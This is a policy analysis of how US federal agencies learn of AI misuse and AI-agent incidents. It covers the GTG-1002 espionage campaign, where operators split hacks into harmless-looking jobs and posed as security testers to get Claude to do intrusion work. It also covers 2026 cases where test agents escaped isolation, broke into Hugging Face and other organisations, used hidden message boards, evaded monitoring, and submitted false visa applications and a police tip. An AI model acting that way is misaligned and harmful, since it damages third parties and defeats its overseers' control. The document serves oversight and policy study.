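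Once the final rule takes effect, the act will also require any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to give it to CISA within 24 hours, even if another law would normally restrict sharing it within the executive branch. If the developer told only the FBI, CISA should hear about the theft by the next day. The requirement might also cover a report that California forwarded to the FBI, because it applies to reports from any "entity" and a state office is arguably one, but that reading is untested.

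CISA can also sign agreements with other agencies so that a company files only once. If the Pentagon's form and deadline were similar enough to CISA's, a contractor could report to the Pentagon alone, and the two agencies would share the information. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

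Agencies may use a CIRCIA report only for certain purposes, including cybersecurity, identifying a threat, prosecuting the attackers, and responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. After a theft of model weights, agencies could clearly use the report to trace the intruders and warn other developers. Whether they could use it to prepare for a weapon that someone might build with the stolen model is less certain, because a general danger may not be a "specific threat".

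Other recipients work under different restrictions:

- The FBI can share most of what a company tells it, but a court rule keeps evidence presented to a grand jury secret, with some exceptions for national security.
- Bank regulators treat what they learn while supervising a bank as confidential and control who else may see it.
- The Pentagon may pass a contractor's information to counterintelligence and law enforcement investigators.
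- Under the Trade Secrets Act, any federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime.

The criminal penalty might make a cautious official wait for a lawyer before emailing a description of the stolen model to another department. CIRCIA's 24-hour rule would remove that hesitation, but only for cyber incidents. It would not require anyone to pass on a developer's report that a user was getting help with a pathogen.

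## Developers' own notices of state-backed misuse

No federal rule clearly requires a developer to tell the government that a foreign state has used its model to attack someone else. The victims may have to report the break-ins, but the developer's own data and systems have not been compromised. Some developers have notified the authorities anyway, though their public accounts mention this only briefly and usually don't name the agency.

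Anthropic published the most detailed of these accounts in November 2025. It concerns a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002.

### How Anthropic caught the group

GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators built software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Each job looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

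Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw in a target's systems, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group went after about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators had to check everything, because Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a discovery.

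The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the transcript of a hearing on 17 December 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, explained there how the company detected a hacking campaign. An automated monitoring system flagged suspicious activity in mid-September, within two weeks of the hackers' first confirmed attack, and staff began investigating. The hackers had delayed detection by spreading the work across many accounts and hiding where their traffic came from. Investigators attributed the campaign to China partly because the operators worked Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese public holidays.

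### What Anthropic told the government

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and, according to its report, "coordinated with authorities as we gathered actionable intelligence". Later in the report, Anthropic says it "notified relevant authorities and industry partners". It does not name an agency or a country in either passage.

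Graham was a little more specific in his written testimony, telling the committee that the company had been able to share information about the threat with "the U.S. Government". So at least one federal body presumably heard from Anthropic directly, but he did not say which.

Representative Josh Brecheen asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security had been working with Anthropic, so that the committee could thank it. Graham replied that he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Representative Dale Strong then asked what Homeland Security and CISA can see when hackers misuse AI tools, and Graham said he was not familiar with that either. Graham runs a research team, and a different team at Anthropic investigates misuse, so his answers do not show that the company bypassed the department. But the committee, which oversees CISA, did not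 learn at the hearing whether CISA had received the notice.

Anthropic published its findings on 13 November, about eight weeks after detecting the campaign. If it contacted the government during its ten-day investigation, as its report implies, officials knew roughly seven weeks before the public did. California's and New York's reporting laws were not in force in September 2025, and neither would have applied to a few break-ins with no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. Notice during the investigation would still have been respectable timing for a voluntary report. It would have met California's 15-day deadline but might have missed New York's 72-hour one.

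The delay before publication is harder to judge. Anthropic had already alerted the hackers by banning their accounts, so early publication would not have been their first warning. It may have wanted time to confirm who they were or to let victims repair their systems. The government may also have asked it to wait. Anthropic has not publicly explained the delay or said when it first contacted officials, what it sent them, or whether they replied with anything useful.

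### Doubts about the public account

Security researchers complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the hackers used only off-the-shelf techniques.

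Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said it did not want to make them public. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information but got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

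Some indicators are kept private for good reason, since hackers will stop using servers they see on a list. But a bank or hospital without an agreement with Anthropic had no way to check its own systems. Murray contrasts Anthropic's approach with a warning about Chinese espionage that CISA and its foreign partners had recently published, which included detailed indicators. A federal recipient could have done the same with Anthropic's data, possibly without revealing its source.

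Some critics also doubted the substance of Anthropic's disclosure. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that the Chinese embassy called the attribution to China "unfounded speculation" and that independent agencies had not confirmed it at the time. Part of this argument would have been settled if a named agency had confirmed that it had examined the evidence, but Anthropic said it had told "relevant authorities" without naming them, so journalists did not know whom to ask.

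### Questions from Congress

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and the company sent Graham instead. The committee's letter takes most of its facts about the campaign from Anthropic's public report and repeats almost word for word the report's line about coordinating with authorities.

On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose White House office coordinates federal cyber policy. They asked when Anthropic had notified his office or one of the agencies it works with, which agencies were investigating, and how those agencies were helping the company and the victims. They also asked whether the hackers had targeted U.S. agencies or contractors. Graham later testified that the targets were foreign governments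 and global companies, which suggests that the government victims were foreign but doesn't establish whether any of the companies were American contractors.

The senators asked for answers by 9 January 2026. If Cairncross replied, his answer does not appear to be public.

At the House hearing, Anthropic's Graham was asked whether companies and the government were sharing threat intelligence fast enough. He said that it "should always happen faster and more". He wanted channels like those that banks and electric utilities already have, and in written answers after the hearing he urged Congress to establish them formally. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, suggested a working group that would report to Congress, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* also noted. He also promised the witnesses that he would answer his phone at any hour, though a congressman cannot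 get a search warrant or warn every hospital in the country.

By April 2026 some of this contact had become more regular. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the House committee's staff separate classified briefings on their newest models and the risks to critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The staff also heard about a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" efforts to copy American models. Such briefings help Congress write laws, but they don't replace notifying an agency that can investigate a particular attack.

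### How other notices compare

Anthropic's vague wording is normal for the industry. In August 2025 the company disclosed that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, earning money for their government in breach of sanctions. It again said that it had informed the relevant authorities.

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. Its October 2025 report described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had been used to ask ChatGPT for help designing tools to monitor social media. OpenAI said it bans such accounts and shares what it learns with partners where appropriate, but did not say whether those partners include the government.

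Google came closer to naming a recipient in January 2025, when it described how government-backed groups, including Iranian and Chinese ones, had used its Gemini model. It said that it works with law enforcement when appropriate, but not whether it had contacted anyone about those groups. At the time they were mostly using Gemini for research, writing and fixing code. Google's Royal Hansen told the House hearing that by December the company had found hackers using malware that calls on an AI model during an attack to write new code or disguise itself.

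Microsoft was more direct about the kind of authority it was dealing with in the case of Storm-2139, a criminal network that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services. It sued the network's members and announced in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign law enforcement. It withheld the names of two suspects in the United States to avoid disrupting a possible investigation.

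| Actor | Company | Detected | Published | Authority named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | "Relevant authorities"; "the U.S. Government" in later testimony |
| North Korean remote workers | Anthropic | Not stated | 27 August 2025 | Relevant authorities, unspecified |
| Accounts linked to Chinese government bodies | OpenAI | Not stated | 7 October 2025 | None; unspecified partners |
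| Government-backed users of Gemini | Google | Not stated | 29 January 2025 | Law enforcement, as a general policy |
| Storm-2139, a criminal network | Microsoft | July 2024 | January and February 2025 | American and foreign law enforcement |

Companies can probably discuss criminal cases more easily because those cases are supposed to end in a public trial. An espionage investigation may never become public, and an intelligence agency that received a notice might ask the company not to mention it. That would explain some of the silence about GTG-1002, but not why a company couldn't give Congress the agency's name in private.

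### Why companies tell the government without having to

A company that reports misuse can improve its reputation and support its policy positions. Daniel Card, a security researcher, dismissed the GTG-1002 report as "marketing guff", and Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it already supported. Graham told the House committee that the campaign showed why the United States should keep restricting exports of advanced chips. He reasoned that because the best models were American, Chinese hackers had to use a service whose owner could catch them and tell the government.

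Developers can notify the government more easily when they already have contacts there. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI and regularly briefed officials on its models. Hansen said that Google works on security with the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. A young laboratory that has just trained its first frontier model may know nobody at these agencies.

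Companies also need help to protect victims. Anthropic could see what the hackers typed into Claude, but it could not inspect the networks they had entered. The FBI can visit an American victim, and it has contacts with police and security services abroad. The NSA may recognise a group from its earlier operations. Companies also have some self-interest in reporting, since they will want to show that they raised the alarm early if a victim later sues.

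Because the notice is voluntary, the company chooses which of these agencies to notify about the misuse, and that choice affects what is likely to happen next. After the export-control letter of June 2026, a developer would have good reason not to notify the Commerce Department first.

### What a developer may lawfully hand over

Privacy law also affects what developers can put in a notice. If a developer finds that a user has asked its model to sort files stolen from an American defence supplier, the most useful evidence for the FBI would be the full conversation and the account details. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may stop the developer from volunteering either.

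The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. These companies may give account records, such as names and internet addresses, to private parties, but not to a U.S. government agency unless an exception applies. A developer covered by the act could therefore share a suspected spy's account details more easily with a rival AI company than with the FBI.

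Several exceptions could apply to the stolen files, although none fits well:

- A provider may disclose information to protect its own rights or property. The user has broken the developer's terms of service, but the main victim is the defence supplier.
- It may disclose information to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Espionage rarely qualifies, though help with a weapon might.
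- It may pass evidence of a crime to the police if it came across the contents inadvertently, which is difficult to claim for a team whose job is to look for misuse.

Whether the act covers AI developers is unsettled. Congress wrote it for early email and for companies that processed other firms' data. A chatbot arguably provides "computer storage or processing services" to the public, which is part of the act's definition of a covered service. But the act protects contents held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorised to access them for purposes other than storage or processing, and many developers reserve the right to read conversations for safety or to train models on them. A user's foreign nationality wouldn't resolve the question, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that the act protects foreign citizens too.

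The 2015 information-sharing law lets a developer share technical indicators despite these limits and shields it from liability for doing so, but the law wouldn't cover everything the user typed. A cautious developer would therefore give the FBI a general description of the misuse and the technical traces the hackers left. The FBI could then ask the developer to preserve the account for 90 days while agents sought a warrant for the conversations. So a first notice can contain little detail even when the company wants to help.

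Officials also have to be careful when they ask a company follow-up questions. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and it generally does not apply when a company searches its users' accounts on its own initiative. But if the FBI asked the company to search a particular account, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence.

Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they discover, and the Stored Communications Act has an express exception for those reports. Courts have generally held that the reporting duty doesn't turn the companies into government agents, because the law doesn't require them to search. A federal statute on AI incidents could include a similar exception, which would protect a developer that sent the conversation along with its first report.

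### Whether voluntary notice works

The GTG-1002 case is decent evidence that voluntary notice can work. Anthropic detected the misuse, apparently told the government within days, warned victims and later provided a witness to Congress. But the public can count only the cases that companies choose to disclose, and companies are more likely to disclose cases they handled well.

If a developer detected ten state-backed campaigns in a year, told the government about six and published reports on three of those six, outsiders would see three cases, all followed by a notice. They might conclude that the company always notifies the government, though the true rate would be 60%. They would see the same three cases if the company had told the government about all ten.

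Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 labelled groups, not all of them necessarily state-backed. The number of published cases is growing, which may mean that the company is seeing more misuse, detecting it better or publishing more of what it finds. Neither the increase nor the total shows how many cases the company closed without telling anyone.

An older case suggests how many incidents can stay hidden. Hansen reminded the House committee that Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009 and attacked 25 companies. Google announced the attack in January 2010 and said it was working with the relevant U.S. authorities, much the same phrase that Anthropic used 15 years later. Only a few of the other companies, such as Adobe, identified themselves publicly, so Google's announcement was a very poor guide to voluntary disclosure by the others, though some of them may have told the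 FBI privately.

A legal duty to report would not reveal misuse that developers fail to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that Chinese state hackers used a closely monitored American service when they had private models, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, hackers who want to stay hidden are using models that no American developer can monitor. A badly designed duty could also make detection worse, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully.

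A reporting duty would still make a developer's silence easier to interpret. Currently, a developer that discovers state-backed misuse and tells nobody usually breaks no law, so an employee who objects has no violation to point to. Under a duty, the developer could be penalized for not reporting, and an investigator could ask for its list of detected cases and compare it with the reports it had filed.

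Without a new law, the government could run a rough test of how well developers detect and report misuse. The FBI and the NSA sometimes learn about hacking campaigns from their own sources. They could check how many of those campaigns used an American AI model, and in how many of those cases the developer had detected the misuse and already told someone. Hassan and Ernst sought part of this information when they asked Cairncross whether his office knew of any other cases like GTG-1002.

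## How federal agencies learned of the 2026 AI agent intrusions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their own AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during testing or training. No customer was involved, so the FBI had no human hacker to look for, as it does when state-backed groups carry out intrusions. The developers held much of the evidence, and no federal rule clearly required them to share it. Federal agencies learned of the incidents from a victim's complaint, from private briefings, or because the agents had reached the agencies' own websites.

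### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to its technical report on the incident, the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. It did not yet know who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier laboratory, according to Fox Business's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

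Hugging Face presumably told the FBI about the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed its own agents were involved only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies worked out the connection. If Hugging Face had given the FBI the server's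 name, the bureau might have had a lead to OpenAI before OpenAI did.

OpenAI went public about the intrusions on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the company had briefed the Trump administration beforehand. If so, the White House or another office heard within about a day of OpenAI making the connection. The article doesn't identify the office, and it is unclear whether OpenAI also contacted the FBI. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) did not mention federal agencies. In a 28 July update, the company promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

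OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after an internal software server had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI's later investigation established that agents had done this.

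OpenAI took the server offline, fixed weaknesses, told the maker of the software and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It acknowledges that its incident response leaders had not understood the importance of the agents' messages to each other, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

If a federal rule had required developers to report any case of agents taking control of an internal system within 72 hours, counted from 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The report might have changed nothing, since it would have described a problem OpenAI thought it had fixed. An agency that received a notice of every suspicious scan would also soon stop reading them. But administrator-level takeovers are rarer than scans, and an official could have asked OpenAI how it knew that the agents could no longer reach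 the internet.

No independent review has established what OpenAI told the government. The research groups METR and Redwood Research analyzed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ended six days before OpenAI's internal alert, so the review was not designed to cover the company's contacts with officials.

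### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a misunderstanding with a testing contractor. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

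Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic's account doesn't mention telling any federal agency. The company may have done so privately, as it apparently did during the GTG-1002 campaign. If it did not, officials would have learned of the break-ins from its website six days after Anthropic identified them. They are unlikely to have learned earlier from the victims, as the FBI apparently did in July, because the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not known about the break-ins.

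Anthropic's search left out a batch of test records, and a wider scan later found a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic disclosed the January intrusion in September, at least seven months later.

Anthropic later agreed to a METR investigation with much broader terms than OpenAI's. It gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with the investigators. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks. METR can publish what it learns, within the limits of its agreement with the company, but it cannot get a warrant or warn other companies with the government's authority. No federal agency is publicly known to have had similar access.

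### Agents on federal websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. At the SEC, agents collected public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. At the Education Department, the agents found developer keys for access to government data but gathered only public information. OpenAI warned the agencies involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), which gives no dates for the warnings.

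Without those dates, outsiders cannot determine how long OpenAI took to notify each agency. It may have called the day it found a problem, or weeks later. The SEC said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Education Department found no evidence that they affected its website or databases.

The public learned of some of the activity from Transluce, an independent AI evaluation lab. It found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to carry out a crude attack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Transluce also found unwanted agent activity involving the Justice and Commerce departments and state government websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it could not tie all of it to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*,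 a Russian-language report based on Associated Press coverage. A developer's notice covers only activity the developer has found and accepts as its own.

Federal civilian agencies must report compromises of their own systems to CISA, normally within an hour of identifying them. A failed attack and some downloads of public data would probably not have counted as compromises, so CISA may not have heard about these events from the agencies either.

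A case in Australia from the same review period has a clearer timeline. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed access restrictions and got into a medical statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The company said it had found no sign of access to patient records. The timeline is known because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discussed the case publicly. U.S. officials have not published similar dates for the SEC or the Education Department.

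### The visa applications and the police tip

In the visa case, Anthropic told the State Department, whose website its model had used, and then the White House. A State Department official said that a model under test had submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the department's public form, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report that draws on Axios. The department did not process the applications because all 20 were incomplete. There is no public evidence that it noticed on its own that an AI system had filled them in.

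Anthropic contacted the State Department on Thursday 8 October. The next day it told the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created on 4 October, about incidents it had discovered in late September. In a report published on the evening of 9 October, Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. It did not name the organisations because some of them had asked it not to.

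Sources disagree on when the visa applications were filed. MeriTalk reported that The New York Times placed all of them between May and August 2026. PJ Media's commentary piece *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the group of 19 in August 2025, which would mean the State Department learned of them more than 13 months later. The 2026 date is more likely.

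The false tip to the Philadelphia police, a city force rather than a federal agency, is the only one of these incidents with an exact date for every stage. PJ Media reported that a Claude model submitted the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The website's spam filter caught the tip before homicide detectives saw it.

### How long each notice took

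| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government heard | Time until the developer knew | Time from knowledge to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; Trump administration by 21 July, from OpenAI | 9 days from the start | About 1 day |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | No private notice known; public on 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days to publication |
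| Federal websites (OpenAI) | Summer | Not public | Agencies warned; dates not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department on 8 October; task force on 9 October | 4 to 5 months for the first; 3 to 9 weeks for the rest | About 1 to 2½ weeks |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | Australian government on 10 September | 1 to 3 months | 10 to 40 days |

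Where the accounts give only a month, the table shows a range from the earliest to the latest possible date. The visa row uses the 2026 dates.

In most of the cases with known dates, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to tell anyone about it. Anthropic did not detect the Philadelphia tip for 72 days, then took 9 days to call the police. Requiring a report within 72 hours of detection would have shortened the total delay from 81 days to 75. Faster detection would help more, which supports the monitoring requirement that OpenAI suggested to California in August.

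OpenAI's reported briefing on the Hugging Face attack would have met New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic's notice to the State Department would have missed that deadline but might have met California's 15-day one. The Medicare notice would have missed New York's deadline by at least a week and, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, could have missed California's too.

The companies have some defence for not reporting sooner. Anthropic considered the newer incidents less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and said they had minimal real-world effect. Staff who find a strange form submission among many thousands of test records need time to establish which model sent it, where it went and whether there were others. A rushed call to the State Department about one application in May would not have covered the 19 in August.

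A short first notice followed by updates is better than waiting. A nine-day delay is hard to justify for a false tip in a murder case, because detectives could have acted on the tip at any time and a phone call would have been enough to stop them. The first account is often incomplete anyway. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had also used exposed credentials on a small number of other services. By September, it had emerged that agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet about this for weeks. News of the federal websites and the Medicare portal followed. A government office that received one report in July and no updates would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

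### Whether California should have received reports

No report to Cal OES about any of these incidents is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that nobody filed one, because no figures on such reports have been published.

None of the incidents clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. No one is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply.

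The Hugging Face attack comes closest, but Cal OES took the position that it did not have to be reported. The other cases are further from the definition:

- In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic's account does not describe them deceiving the company.
- The false tip was misleading, but it was addressed to the police. The model that sent it, Claude Haiku 4.5, comes from Anthropic's line of smaller models and may not have used enough computing power in training to count as a frontier model at all.
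- The visa forms and the collection of public data from federal websites involved no known deception of the developer.

New York's law, which was not yet in force, would probably have produced no reports either. According to Transluce, agents had been active on government websites in California, Illinois and New York. These are the three states that have passed reporting laws, but the laws gave them no clear right to a report from a developer about this activity.

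### What federal bodies did afterwards

Hugging Face's complaint gave the FBI a possible criminal case, but it's hard to see whom prosecutors could charge. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, and OpenAI says nobody there meant the agents to do this. Delangue agreed that there was no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, though the FBI could keep investigating even if it did. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business, and no charges are publicly known.

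CISA is not publicly known to have investigated any of the cases. The voluntary practices it helped write in October would give a developer in OpenAI's position some guidance on whom to tell.

The Commerce Department is not publicly known to have responded to the July attack with anything comparable to its June order against Anthropic, even though the bypass behind that order was not known to have harmed anyone. One important difference is that Anthropic was selling access to Fable 5, while OpenAI said the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. OpenAI itself also restricted the model, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of it. Still, the two decisions would not help a company much in predicting how the government will respond to a notice.

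The federal response to the visa applications came from the task force led by Jay Clayton. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, repair their systems and prevent a repeat.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Investigators may well have added the attack to their questions since then.

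The FTC can demand documents and written answers from a company, and what it collects this way is exempt from FOIA. It may also share the material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. The FTC could use these powers to request records that would fill the gaps in the table, such as the date OpenAI first knew about the SEC incident.

The FTC is less well suited to acting on an incident. Its main tool is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so a case might depend on whether a developer misled customers about its security or failed to take reasonable care. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban, and it normally seeks an order governing the company's future conduct. Such a case can take years. The FTC would be useful for establishing what went wrong in July 2026, but not for stopping agents inside another company's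 network.

#### Congress and the state attorneys general

On 10 August a group of House members asked OpenAI for its logs and a full account of the Hugging Face breach, in a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026). OpenAI took three weeks to reply. On 2 September Casar wrote back, in a letter his office also published, that the answer was insufficient because the company had not released the logs and had pointed him to a presentation it had given at a security conference. In early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported.

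A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that new evidence showed the agents had tried to evade monitoring more extensively than the company had disclosed (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He also complained about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures.

State attorneys general relied partly on the press. A multistate letter of 4 August on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) accuses OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and cites articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site.

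Casar and his colleagues could not force OpenAI to hand over the logs they requested. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, usually with the support of the chair or a majority. Democrats will control both chambers from January, putting Hawley, a Republican, in the minority. The unanswered requests from Blumenthal and Casar, both Democrats, could then become subpoenas if a committee chair agrees to issue them.

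## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House had more leverage over developers than individual members of Congress did, and it began building a reporting channel without waiting for legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and on 15 October the force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report incidents.

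### What the companies signed

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft did not, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company commits itself to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
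- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

In this system, auditors' reports go no further than a committee of the company's board. None of the clauses that The Western Journal quotes commits a company to tell the government about an incident. If an auditor found that a model had broken into a hospital's network during training, the auditor would tell the committee, and the committee would make sure engineers fixed the fault. The company would then have kept its promise without telling the FBI. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, two state offices will receive redacted auditors' reports.

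The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump calls it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. It also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

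Existing law might let the FTC enforce some of the accord. The agency has long treated broken public promises about privacy as a deceptive business practice, and it could try the same argument against a company that promised to hire an auditor and never did. This would not help with incident reports, because the companies do not appear to have promised the government any.

On 3 December officials met the signatories again and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. None of the reported milestones concerns notifying the government.

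### The force and its deadline

Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

The force's leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Trump's post announcing the force, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The heads of the Commerce Department, the FBI and CISA are not among the leaders. If the force received a report of stolen model weights, it would have to ask Commerce to restrict exports, the FBI to get a search warrant or CISA to warn other companies.

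The force's tasks include reviewing how federal agencies learn of AI breaches and failures. It has 120 days to give Trump its recommendations, but the starting date is unclear. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. Either way, the recommendations will probably arrive after the new Congress convenes and the accord's January milestones pass.

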